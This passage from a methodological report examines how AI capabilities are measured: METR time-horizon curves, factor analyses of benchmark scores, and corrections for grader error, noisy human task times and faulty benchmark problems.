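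The common slope probably predicts better because each system has too few results to estimate its own slope well. METR's separate slopes are more realistic in principle, but they also fit the noise in each system's results. An auditor who rejected the common slope because of its known flaw would therefore have made worse forecasts.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, improved on the common-slope curve. They kept the common slope and replaced log t with a flexible function f(log t), which they fitted to all 26 systems together:

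log-odds of success = αⱼ − β f(log t), where αⱼ is the ability of system j

The second model also lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, with a shared effect for each task family, and it allows for agreement between repeated attempts at the same task. If attempts were independent, as METR's likelihood assumes, a system should get the same result on every attempt at a task about 60% of the time, but it actually does so 83% of the time.

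Both models had lower average errors than the common-slope logistic on all twelve held-out measures, though for most individual systems the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. METR had previously tried splines without success. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because METR fitted a separate spline for each system.

The fitted function is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range are hardly more difficult for AI systems. Outside it, difficulty rises roughly in line with log time. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold, and METR's straight line can't capture that difference. For some systems of the GPT-4 era, the new 50% horizons fall outside METR's published intervals, which can happen when an interval doesn't account for error in the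 curve.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published horizons almost exactly match their own ability estimates αⱼ once these are rescaled, and match their corrected horizons less well. METR's model may therefore be a good measure of ability rather than of time horizons. If the straight line is wrong, readers can still use the published figures to rank AI systems by ability, but the figures are unreliable as measures of human time.

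### Tasks of equal length

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the time a task takes people is a rough guide to its difficulty.

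A Bayesian reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026 tried to measure how roughly the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty. It modeled each task's difficulty as depending on that time plus a random deviation. One standard deviation corresponded to a factor of about 4.7 in task length, so a one-hour task that is one standard deviation harder than average for its length is about as difficult as a typical task of nearly five hours.

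With so much variation, an 80% horizon can have two meanings. The "typical" horizon is the length at which the system succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at a randomly chosen task. Suppose, for simplicity, that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. A system with an 80% chance on an average one-hour task would have a 95% chance on one that is one standard deviation easier and a 46% chance on one that is harder by the same amount. The extra difficulty lowers the chance of success by 34 points, while the reduced difficulty raises it by only 15, so the average over all one-hour tasks is below 80%. At 50%, the gains and losses balance, so the two definitions agree.

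In the reanalysis, the typical and marginal 80% horizons differed by roughly a factor of ten or more. For one recent system, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, the typical horizon was about 110 minutes and the marginal horizon about 5, while METR's figure was 42. A claim that the system succeeds on at least 80% of half-hour tasks would pass under the typical horizon and METR's figure but fail under the marginal horizon. The marginal horizon matches the claim because both concern an average over tasks.

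The reanalysis had described METR's method as close to the typical definition. METR staff replied that it is closer to the marginal one, because their curve is fitted to all attempts at tasks of a given length, including the hard ones. Its author withdrew the description but doubted that METR's method captures the marginal horizon without explicitly averaging over the deviations. METR's staff seem to be right. If the curve has the right shape, a regression of success on length estimates average success at each length, which is what "marginal" means.

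That leaves the gap between 5 and 42 minutes unexplained. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model, also using the marginal definition, and his 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had overestimated the deviations in difficulty by treating guesses of human time like measured times. The two careful analysts used much the same data and the same definition, but their results differed by far more than a factor of two.

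### Four trends through the same past

The reanalysis also fitted four shapes to the growth of ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fitted the past about equally well, each with a Brier score of 0.067, but their forecasts differed greatly. Under the curve that levels off, systems almost never reach a 50% horizon of one month, while under the other three they eventually do.

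METR staff objected that the data go back to 2019 and that some of these shapes wouldn't fit the earlier systems. When the author added those systems and refitted the curves, the four shapes still scored about the same. The longer series has a visible kink that none of the smooth curves follows well. METR's own comparison in 2025 had favoured an exponential trend in the horizon over a linear or hyperbolic one, but it didn't include the curve that levels off.

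Growth rates are usually less sensitive to the assumed curve than the horizons themselves. If a wrong curve makes every system's horizon 30% too long, the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although some changed the horizons considerably. Errors that affect old and new systems differently are more serious because they can change the doubling time. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

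### Where the long tasks run out

The dispute over curves is mainly about how much a held-out test can show about the longest tasks. Such a test scores forecasts only for tasks that exist, so two curves that agree up to 30 hours and separate afterwards get the same score on METR's suite, however the task families are reshuffled. Even below 30 hours, the score is an average over the whole suite, which has far more short and medium tasks than long ones. Nguyen and Fithian's improvement came largely from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. For the strongest systems, their curves nearly coincided with the common-slope logistic.

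Using a common slope is sensible even for a strong system with few results on long tasks. Weaker systems' results include both the shorter tasks they usually complete and the longer ones they usually fail, so the slope can be estimated from them and applied to the strong system. This assumes that stronger systems lose reliability with task length at the same rate as weaker ones, and there are few long tasks with which to test that assumption. An auditor could at least make the held-out test harder by fitting each curve to tasks under, say, two hours and scoring its forecasts for longer ones. A curve that failed this test would be a poor choice for extrapolating beyond 30 hours, though one that passed might still be wrong at those lengths.

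METR's announcement of the suite, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), lists 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five have measured human times. The other 26 times are estimates, and their errors add further noise. If the 31 tasks were independent and the system always solved about half and never solved the rest, its average success on them would have a standard error of 9 percentage points. On a curve with Opus 4.6's slope, a 9-point change in success near 50% corresponds to a change in task length by a factor of about 1.8.

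A handful of tasks can therefore change the estimate a lot. About 15% of the suite is public, and when Barry left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other systems' horizons changed by 5–10%. The drop came almost entirely from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100% of attempts, compared with 0–50% for its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the system had memorised them. He thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

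Enlarging the suite in January had similar effects. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and an early GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. Some of this is noise, but METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Kwa adds that METR never defined that distribution precisely. Without a definition, an auditor can't say which GPT-5 figure is more accurate, because a horizon is only defined relative to a population of tasks.

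More long tasks would settle part of the dispute. METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable in May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes robustness checks and diagnostics for the time horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and tasks that are more open-ended. Longer tasks provide data on both sides of a strong system's horizon, until systems improve enough to reach the limit of the new tasks. They could also reveal another flat or steep stretch. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising linearly with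 log time beyond the present range, and warn that checks on a linear model wouldn't detect a change.

Measuring very high reliability would require many more tasks. Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon requires about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no system could score above 98%, and every system's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

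Until there are enough long tasks, an auditor should report the horizon under several curves. As with a learned predictor, she should choose them before seeing the results. The curves that did about equally well in Barry's held-out test are reasonable candidates. If she presumes the claim false, she should pass it only if it holds under all of them after accounting for sampling uncertainty. Some claims don't require a curve. If the developer claims success on at least 80% of tasks that take between 30 minutes and an hour, and a list of such tasks exists, she can test the system on a random sample from the list and count how many it completes.

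## One capability or many

METR's time horizon, like ability in the simpler item response models, sums up a system in a single number. The dispute over curves was about how to turn that number into success rates, but one number may not be enough to describe what a system can do. If one number is enough, an auditor can use a system's results on a few benchmarks to estimate roughly how it will do on others, and a developer whose system leads a general index can claim to be ahead in coding, banking and physics. Otherwise, two systems with the same number can have different strengths, and the developer needs separate evidence for each field.

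### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a single number of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and updates it as results come in. Few systems have scores on every benchmark, and older benchmarks become so easy that they no longer distinguish new systems. The method behind the index, developed by Ho and colleagues, therefore links benchmarks through the systems that have scores on several of them. It applies the two-parameter item response curve to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, giving each system a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Ho and colleagues fitted this curve to 1,324 scores, from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores.

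Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would stretching the whole scale and reducing the slopes to match. To fix the scale, they gave the common-sense test WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5 then has a capability of 2.65, which implies a score of 93% on WinoGrande, and GPT-4 has 1.60, which implies 83%. (The published index uses different units.)

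The curve gives two systems of equal capability the same expected score on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues don't believe a single number really captures what a system can do, but they used one for simplicity. It works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the curve's predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average, though they would probably be less accurate for scores not used in the fit.

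The errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests systems on images as well as text, Gemini systems did better than predicted and several Claude systems did worse. Greg Burnham analysed nearly the same data in 2025 and found a second dimension he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

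The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though every system's answers stayed the same.

### How factor analysis works

Psychologists have argued about one ability or many since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Their main tool is factor analysis, which works on AI systems as follows:

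1. Make a table with a row for each system and a column for each benchmark, and rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks.
3. Look for a small number of unobserved factors that would produce those correlations. Each score is a weighted sum of the factors plus a remainder specific to the benchmark, and the weights are called loadings.

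If there is only one factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Two coding benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should then have a correlation of 0.72. If the actual correlation is 0.85, they share something that the factor doesn't cover, and the analyst may need a second factor. The variation that the factors account for is called the common variance. The remainder contains noise and the quirks of individual benchmarks. Burnham's method, principal component analysis, doesn't separate the common variance from the remainder.

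With two or more factors, the loadings aren't unique. An analyst can replace "general ability" and "coding" with mixtures of the two and reproduce the correlations equally well. Analysts usually choose the version in which each benchmark has few large loadings, because it's the easiest to interpret.

To decide how many factors to keep, analysts use eigenvalues. The first eigenvalue measures how much of the total variation a single dimension can account for, the second measures how much a further dimension adds, and so on. Each benchmark contributes 1 to the total, so the eigenvalues of twelve benchmarks add up to 12. There are several rules:

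- Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, since a factor below that accounts for less than a single benchmark does.
- In the scree test, the analyst plots the eigenvalues in order and keeps those before the curve flattens out.
- In parallel analysis, she simulates many tables of random numbers of the same size. She keeps the first factor if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the first eigenvalues from the random tables, and treats later factors in the same way.
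- With an information criterion, like the one in HiBayES, she chooses between models with different numbers of factors.

Different rules and data have led to very different numbers of factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 systems and found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Zhu (2026) reports in *One Capability or Many?* that Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight factors among 60 systems on 44 benchmarks, using Kaiser's rule and a threshold for the total variance explained.

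The result of parallel analysis also depends on the number of systems. With 12 benchmarks, the first eigenvalue of random data can reach 1.8 for 96 systems but stays below about 1.2 for thousands of systems. Parallel analysis can therefore detect a weak second factor in a large table and miss the same factor in a small one.

### Size and release date

Among schoolchildren of different ages, height is correlated with vocabulary because both increase with age. Benchmark scores may likewise be correlated across AI systems because larger or newer systems are better at nearly everything, even if coding and reasoning are separate abilities.

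In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns tries to remove the effect of size from the scores of 4,395 open systems on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard. For each kind, he fitted a scaling law, an S-shaped curve that predicts a system's score from the logarithm of its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and subtracted the predicted score from the actual one. The average correlation between kinds of task fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Parallel analysis supported five factors before the adjustment and six after it, though support for the sixth was marginal. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between tasks but leaves much of it unexplained.

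Kearns also builds size into the factor model itself. In an ordinary factor model, the first factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and larger systems tended to score higher on it. In his model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, and he concludes that this removed a dominant factor that stood in for size. But his model also transforms the scores to suit an S-shaped curve. With the transformation but no term for size, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, so the more even split seems to come from the transformation.

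He then tested whether his factors predict results on a kind of task left out of the model. Their average squared error was lower than that of principal components (1.16 compared with 1.47), but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.64).

### Zhu's two tests

Most frontier developers no longer publish the size of their systems, so Zhu adjusts for release date instead. The scores come from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Its operator, Artificial Analysis, runs every system under the same harness. Ninety-six configurations, each a single system at one reasoning setting, had scores on twelve benchmarks.

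Four of the benchmarks, called "economic", imitate paid work or multi-step work with tools. They are GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line work), τ²-Bench (tool use in conversations) and τ³-Banking. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific problems, coding, long documents and following instructions. Zhu wanted to know whether the economic benchmarks measure something a general index doesn't.

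The analysis plan contained four hypotheses, the second in two parts. Zhu saved the plan an hour before capturing the data but deposited it publicly only afterwards.

| Hypothesis | Threshold in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of common variance | 74.5%, met |
| That factor tracks release date | Date explains at least 30% of its variation | 50.5%, met |
| Adjusting for date shrinks it | Share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points, not met |
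| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor after adjusting for date | Only one factor kept, not met |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than a mean index | Interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks gain | 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055), met with linear methods |

Before the adjustment for date, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, or 79% of the total variation, and the second was 0.91. The corresponding limits from random data were 1.79 and 1.57, so parallel analysis kept one factor. Kaiser's rule also gave one factor, but an information criterion gave four. The 74.5% comes from a three-factor model, since the single factor in a one-factor model accounts for all the common variance by definition.

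The near miss on the date adjustment is uninformative because the 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. With one row per underlying system, the fall was 24.1 points, which would have passed the 15-point threshold. Zhu also admits setting that threshold after misreading Kearns, mistaking the difference between his 72% and 41% for the effect of adjusting for size.

When Zhu forced three factors onto the date-adjusted scores, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. It is doubtful whether that factor is economic, because other kinds of benchmark also loaded heavily on it. A harder set of Terminal-Bench tasks, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, loaded at 0.82. A test of factual knowledge that penalises made-up answers loaded at 0.69, a higher loading than two of the economic benchmarks had. Zhu treats the pattern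 as exploratory.

Zhu tested the last hypothesis with leave-one-benchmark-out prediction:

1. Choose one benchmark as the target and remove it from the table.
2. Divide the systems into five groups and set one group aside.
3. Using the other four groups, summarise the remaining eleven benchmarks in two ways, as a plain mean and as three factor scores. Fit a regression that predicts the target from each summary.
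4. Predict the target for the group set aside, and record the squared errors. Repeat for each group.
5. Subtract the errors with three factors from the errors with the mean. Resample the systems many times to get an interval for the average difference.

The analyst estimates the factors again for each group because, in any held-out test, the systems being predicted must play no part in the fitting.

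The mean index explained 77% of the variation in economic scores, and the three factors explained 81%. With each benchmark scaled to have a variance of 1, the three factors reduced squared error by 0.037 compared with the mean index. They reduced it on all four economic benchmarks, although the interval for τ²-Bench included zero. Using two, four or five factors also did better than the mean index.

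### How secure the gain is

The plan didn't specify a learning method. Zhu reports the result for ridge regression, a linear method that keeps coefficients small, because it had the lowest errors with both summaries. A similar linear method gave nearly the same gain. With random forests and gradient-boosted trees, the three factors did worse than the mean on all four benchmarks, by an average of 0.23 and 0.18 respectively. The linear result deserves more weight, because the tree methods were less accurate even when given only the mean, and 96 rows may be too few for them to make good use of three inputs. Still, the conclusion depends on the choice of method, and the interval doesn't include that uncertainty.

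The gain may also come partly from better weights. With a linear method, a prediction from three factors is a weighted sum of the eleven benchmarks, with weights that suit the target, while the mean weights them equally. A single index with well-chosen weights might also have outperformed the mean. Zhu tried the first factor alone, but it explained only 11% of the variation in economic scores, probably because its direction is hard to estimate from these data.

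The gain in prediction is compatible with the failure to find an economic factor. The second eigenvalue of 0.91 is about 8% of the total variation, which can be enough to improve a forecast slightly. To pass parallel analysis, it would have had to reach 1.57. That threshold is very demanding here because the random tables used to set it have no dominant first factor. In the actual data, the first dimension leaves only 2.47 for the other eleven, so the second would have needed nearly two thirds of what remained.

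The two tests also address different questions. The search for an economic factor tests whether those four benchmarks stand apart from the rest, while the prediction test checks whether the whole set of benchmarks contains more than one dimension. Three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than the mean did, by 0.048 on average. Most plausibly, economic and academic benchmarks share some smaller dimensions besides the dominant one.

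Neither the mean nor the three factors can predict scores accurately enough to settle the 80% claim, and the learned predictors can't either. If systems' scores on a benchmark had a standard deviation of 15 points, predictions from the mean would typically be off by about 7 points and those from three factors by 6.5.

### Ranking and spacing

A scale can put systems in the right order and still be wrong about the distances between them. If four systems score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on one scale and 1, 2, 3 and 7 on another, the rankings are the same, but the best system leads the next by 1 point on the first scale and by 4 points on the second.

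*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how fast the price of a fixed level of AI capability fell between January 2025 and July 2026. It measures capability on a scale much like Epoch's, fitted to 4,605 scores, with ten benchmarks as anchors that link older systems to newer ones. On six of the nine anchors that could be checked, systems from different release years scored differently despite having the same estimated capability. Newer systems may have been trained on those benchmarks, though systems from different years also differ in other ways.

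Zhu then refitted the scale without the six suspect anchors. Across 496 systems, the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998. But the estimated annual fall in price shrank from 59% to 32% (from 0.89 to 0.38 in the logarithm of the price), because the price difference associated with a given difference in capability had roughly halved.

The size of this change depends on how the analyst handles errors in the capability estimates. It is 0.51 if the estimates are treated as exact, and 0.40 after a standard correction for their errors. The method Zhu specified in advance gives 0.17, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.67, so by that method there may have been no change. (Zhu quotes 0.49 in *One Capability or Many?*, apparently from an earlier version of the study.) The price estimate was this sensitive even though the rankings agreed almost perfectly.

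Claims about the speed of AI progress have the same weakness. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best systems improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. This near-doubling is meaningful only if a unit represents the same amount of progress at both ends of the scale. Their method for detecting accelerations also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with steady progress. The estimated increase fell just short of their threshold of a doubling.

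An auditor can accept a claim that one system ranks above another if the order stays the same under different choices of benchmarks. A claim that one system improved twice as much as another, or that progress has accelerated, also needs evidence that the distances between scores are similarly stable.

### What could settle the question

Most of this evidence comes from using benchmark scores to predict other benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues also compared their scale with METR's time horizons, which come from a separate set of tasks. Their scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while the typical single benchmark accounted for 62%. This suggests that combining benchmarks captures something useful. However, METR's tasks are mostly in software, and both measures rise with release date, so they would correlate somewhat even if they measured different abilities.

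The outside checks in Zhu's price study have similar limits. Across 69 systems, the capability scale correlated at 0.70 with LMArena's ranking by human preference. It correlated at 0.93 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the two draw on the same collection of benchmark results. Zhu concedes that almost any competent measure would pass these checks. A stricter check used results on individual questions from five benchmarks. Ability on a single benchmark typically had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the overall scale, but only 0.10 for chess puzzles.

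A better criterion would be how well systems released within a few months of each other do real professional work, as judged by independent assessors. General progress over time could then explain little of the agreement. If the economic benchmarks predicted that performance better than a general index did, they would be measuring something the index does not. If they did no better, a buyer could rely on the index for that kind of work.

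Researchers also need to test their factors on new data. In a confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst states in advance which benchmarks load on which factor, sets the other loadings to zero, and checks how well the model fits. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried to explain the results of 591 systems using abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. They settled on a general factor plus one that combined reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Because they chose that model after seeing the data, it too needs a test on other systems.

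Researchers could test Zhu's three-factor pattern this way on a later set of systems. The plan for the prediction test should name the learning method and include a well-weighted single index for comparison. It should also withhold all four economic benchmarks at once, because Zhu predicted each one partly from the other three.

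## Measurement error in tasks, graders and elicitation

The methods so far treat every recorded success as real. More data reduces the harm from some measurement errors but not others.

Random variation between runs widens the auditor's interval but does not bias the estimate. Random error in an explanatory variable, such as the human completion times in METR's curves, flattens the fitted slope, and adding tasks does not correct this. A grader that passes too many wrong answers inflates the score, and adding tasks only makes the inflated estimate more precise.

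Grading mistakes bias the measured success rate even when they are random. Suppose a grader misgrades 10% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. A system with a true success rate of 80% then loses 8 percentage points from correct answers marked wrong and gains 2 from incorrect answers marked right, so it scores 74%.

### Correcting for a grader's error rates

A grader's sensitivity is the share of correct attempts that it passes. Its specificity is the share of incorrect attempts that it fails. The observed pass rate combines correct attempts that passed with incorrect ones that slipped through:

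observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate, which gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader in the audit of the 80% claim is lenient, with a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.70. Correcting for its errors lowers the observed 83% to 0.53/0.69, or 76.8%. The correction also divides the standard error by 0.69, which raises it from 0.0218 to 0.032. With this grader, a system with a true rate of exactly 80% would score about 85%, so the auditor shouldn't compare the raw score with 80%. If she presumes the claim false, she rejects it because the lower limit of 0.716 is below 0.80. If she presumes it true, she still can't reject it,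 because the upper limit is 0.82.

A strict grader has the opposite effect. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, an observed 83% would mean a true rate of 92%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader overstates low true rates and understates high ones. The observed and true rates are equal when the true rate is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 97% for the lenient grader and 9% for the strict one.

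Usually the auditor has to estimate the error rates from attempts that people have also marked. Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate θ:

variance = [V + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here V is the variance of the observed rate, q₁ is the sensitivity, q₀ is the specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and incorrect attempts that people have marked. If they mark 200 attempts in the same proportions as in the audit, about 154 are correct and 46 are incorrect, and the standard error rises to 0.040. Most of the increase comes from estimating the specificity from only 46 incorrect attempts. Lee and colleagues suggest marking a small pilot set and then choosing the mix of correct and incorrect attempts that minimises the variance. Here that would be about 1.4 incorrect attempts for every correct one, and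 the standard error would be 0.037.

The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so it becomes unstable when this denominator is small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The denominator was 0.38 for answers from one small system, Qwen 2.5, but only 0.09 for those from another, Gemma 3. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies the standard error by more than ten.

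The same example shows why error rates measured on one system may not apply to another. Lee and colleagues prove that the correction remains valid when the mix of answers changes, if the grader's error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct. In Fiedler's biology data, the error rates also depended on which system wrote the answer, so using one set of rates for both systems produced a confident conclusion that the better system was worse.

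### Marking a random subsample by hand

An auditor can avoid assumptions about the grader by having people re-mark a random sample of the audited system's own attempts. For each sampled attempt, she subtracts the grader's mark from the human mark. She then adds the average difference to the grader's overall pass rate, as in prediction-powered inference. This removes the bias however poor the grader is.

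Dell and Rambachan (2026) point out in *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review of AI-generated data in economics, that the marks reviewers assign by hand have to apply a stated standard consistently, but don't have to express an ultimate truth. If the reviewers can't agree on what counts as a solved task, the claim being audited may need a clearer scoring rule.

The table compares standard errors for the running example, assuming a true rate of 76.8% and independent grading mistakes. Each re-marked attempt comes from a different task. The middle column uses hand marks from a separate set with the same mix of answers.

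| Attempts marked by hand | Hand marks alone | Correction with estimated error rates | Correction by average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.060 | 0.058 | 0.047 |
| 200 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.033 |

With 50 hand marks, the average-difference correction is clearly the best of the three. With 200, one for each task, the auditor would do better to ignore the lenient grader, which adds only three further attempts at tasks that people have already marked. An automatic grader saves work mainly when it can mark many more tasks than people can.

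### Several graders with the same blind spots

Using several AI graders appears to be a cheap substitute for hand marking. Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a model for combining fallible observers, which *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) restates for AI graders. In this model, each grader has its own sensitivity and specificity. A pass from a grader multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), so a reliable grader's vote counts for more. With at least three graders, the model can estimate the error rates from patterns of agreement, without any hand marks.

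Multiplying the graders' likelihood ratios is valid only if the graders make their mistakes independently, given whether the answer is correct. Suppose three graders each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before grading. If all three pass it, multiplying gives odds of 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, that it is correct. If the three always make the same mistakes, the odds are only 9 to 1.

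Actual AI graders fall between these extremes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine AI graders had an average correlation of 0.39. By the design-effect formula for families of tasks, the nine are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Adding more graders with the same correlation would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than three independent graders.

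Choosing more varied graders doesn't reliably remove shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten graders provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the family of AI systems, the style of prompt or the training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. The likely reason, according to Dell and Rambachan, is that leading AI systems have similar designs and overlapping training data. If graders share errors, Dawid and Skene's model treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy and underestimates their error rates. Checking the graders against a hand-marked sample would reveal the underestimate.

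### Noise in human task lengths

To see what noise in human task lengths does to METR's time horizons, suppose an analyst fits a straight line to some outcome but has only noisy measurements of the explanatory variable x. The noise spreads the measurements out without changing the outcomes, so the line becomes flatter. This is called attenuation:

fitted slope = true slope × (variance of x) / (variance of x + variance of the noise)

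If the true values have a standard deviation of 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the fitted slope is 4/5 of the true slope. More data makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias. Noise flattens logistic curves in much the same way.

As with METR's software mistake, a flatter curve raises the strongest systems' 50% horizons. It also generally lowers 80% horizons. Unusually long recorded task lengths are also more likely to be too long than too short, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

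In the analysis that METR published in March 2026, Alexander Barry estimated the noise by comparing people who had completed the same task, and by comparing researchers' estimates with measured times. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of 3 of the task's estimated true length, and about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4. He then used simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), which adds noise to the data to learn what removing it would do:

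1. Set the amount of noise already present. On the scale of natural logarithms, Barry used a variance of 0.78²/n for a task that n people had completed and 1.05² for an estimated length. He treated the very short tasks as noiseless.
2. Add more noise, with a variance of λ times the existing amount. Create 200 noisy datasets for each value of λ, and fit the time-horizon curve to each.
3. Fit an exponential trend to the resulting horizons, relative to the original one, as λ increases.
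4. Follow the trend back to λ = −1, where the noise would be zero.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the adjustment cut the 50% horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%. Under the common-slope curve, the adjustment cut the 50% horizon by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes, which is close to the first adjusted estimate. This agreement is encouraging, but both estimates rely on the same assumptions about the noise.

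Overall, Barry estimates that correcting for noise would reduce frontier systems' 50% horizons by roughly 30%, but he can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The fourth step extrapolates beyond any data he could simulate. When he doubled the existing noise, Opus 4.6's horizon stayed the same in some simulated datasets and more than doubled in others. A cruder check, which capped all task lengths at 8 hours, lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by 10–15%.

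An analyst using SIMEX must also know the variance and type of the noise being removed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that the variance can't be recovered from the task lengths and results alone, so it has to come from elsewhere, as Barry's did from repeated human attempts. A SIMEX trend that rises with added noise also doesn't distinguish classical error from Berkson error. In classical error, the recorded times scatter around the true length, as Barry assumed, while in Berkson error the true lengths scatter around the recorded value, as they might if a researcher recorded a varied group of tasks as "about four hours". Berkson error doesn't flatten a straight line, so an analyst who mistook it for classical error would correct a bias that wasn't there. The distinction matters most for the longest tasks, and METR relies on researchers' estimates for most of those.

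### Faulty tasks

Even a perfect grader can't make up for a wrong answer key or wrong instructions. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After people checked the problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. These changes affected 19 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier.

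Correcting scores takes less work when the fault is in the grader than when it is in the problem statement. An earlier changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes one problem of each kind. Epoch could re-grade saved answers to the problem with the faulty grader, but it had to run systems again on the one with the faulty statement because they had been answering the wrong question. Auditors should therefore keep every attempt so that they can correct grading mistakes without paying for new runs.

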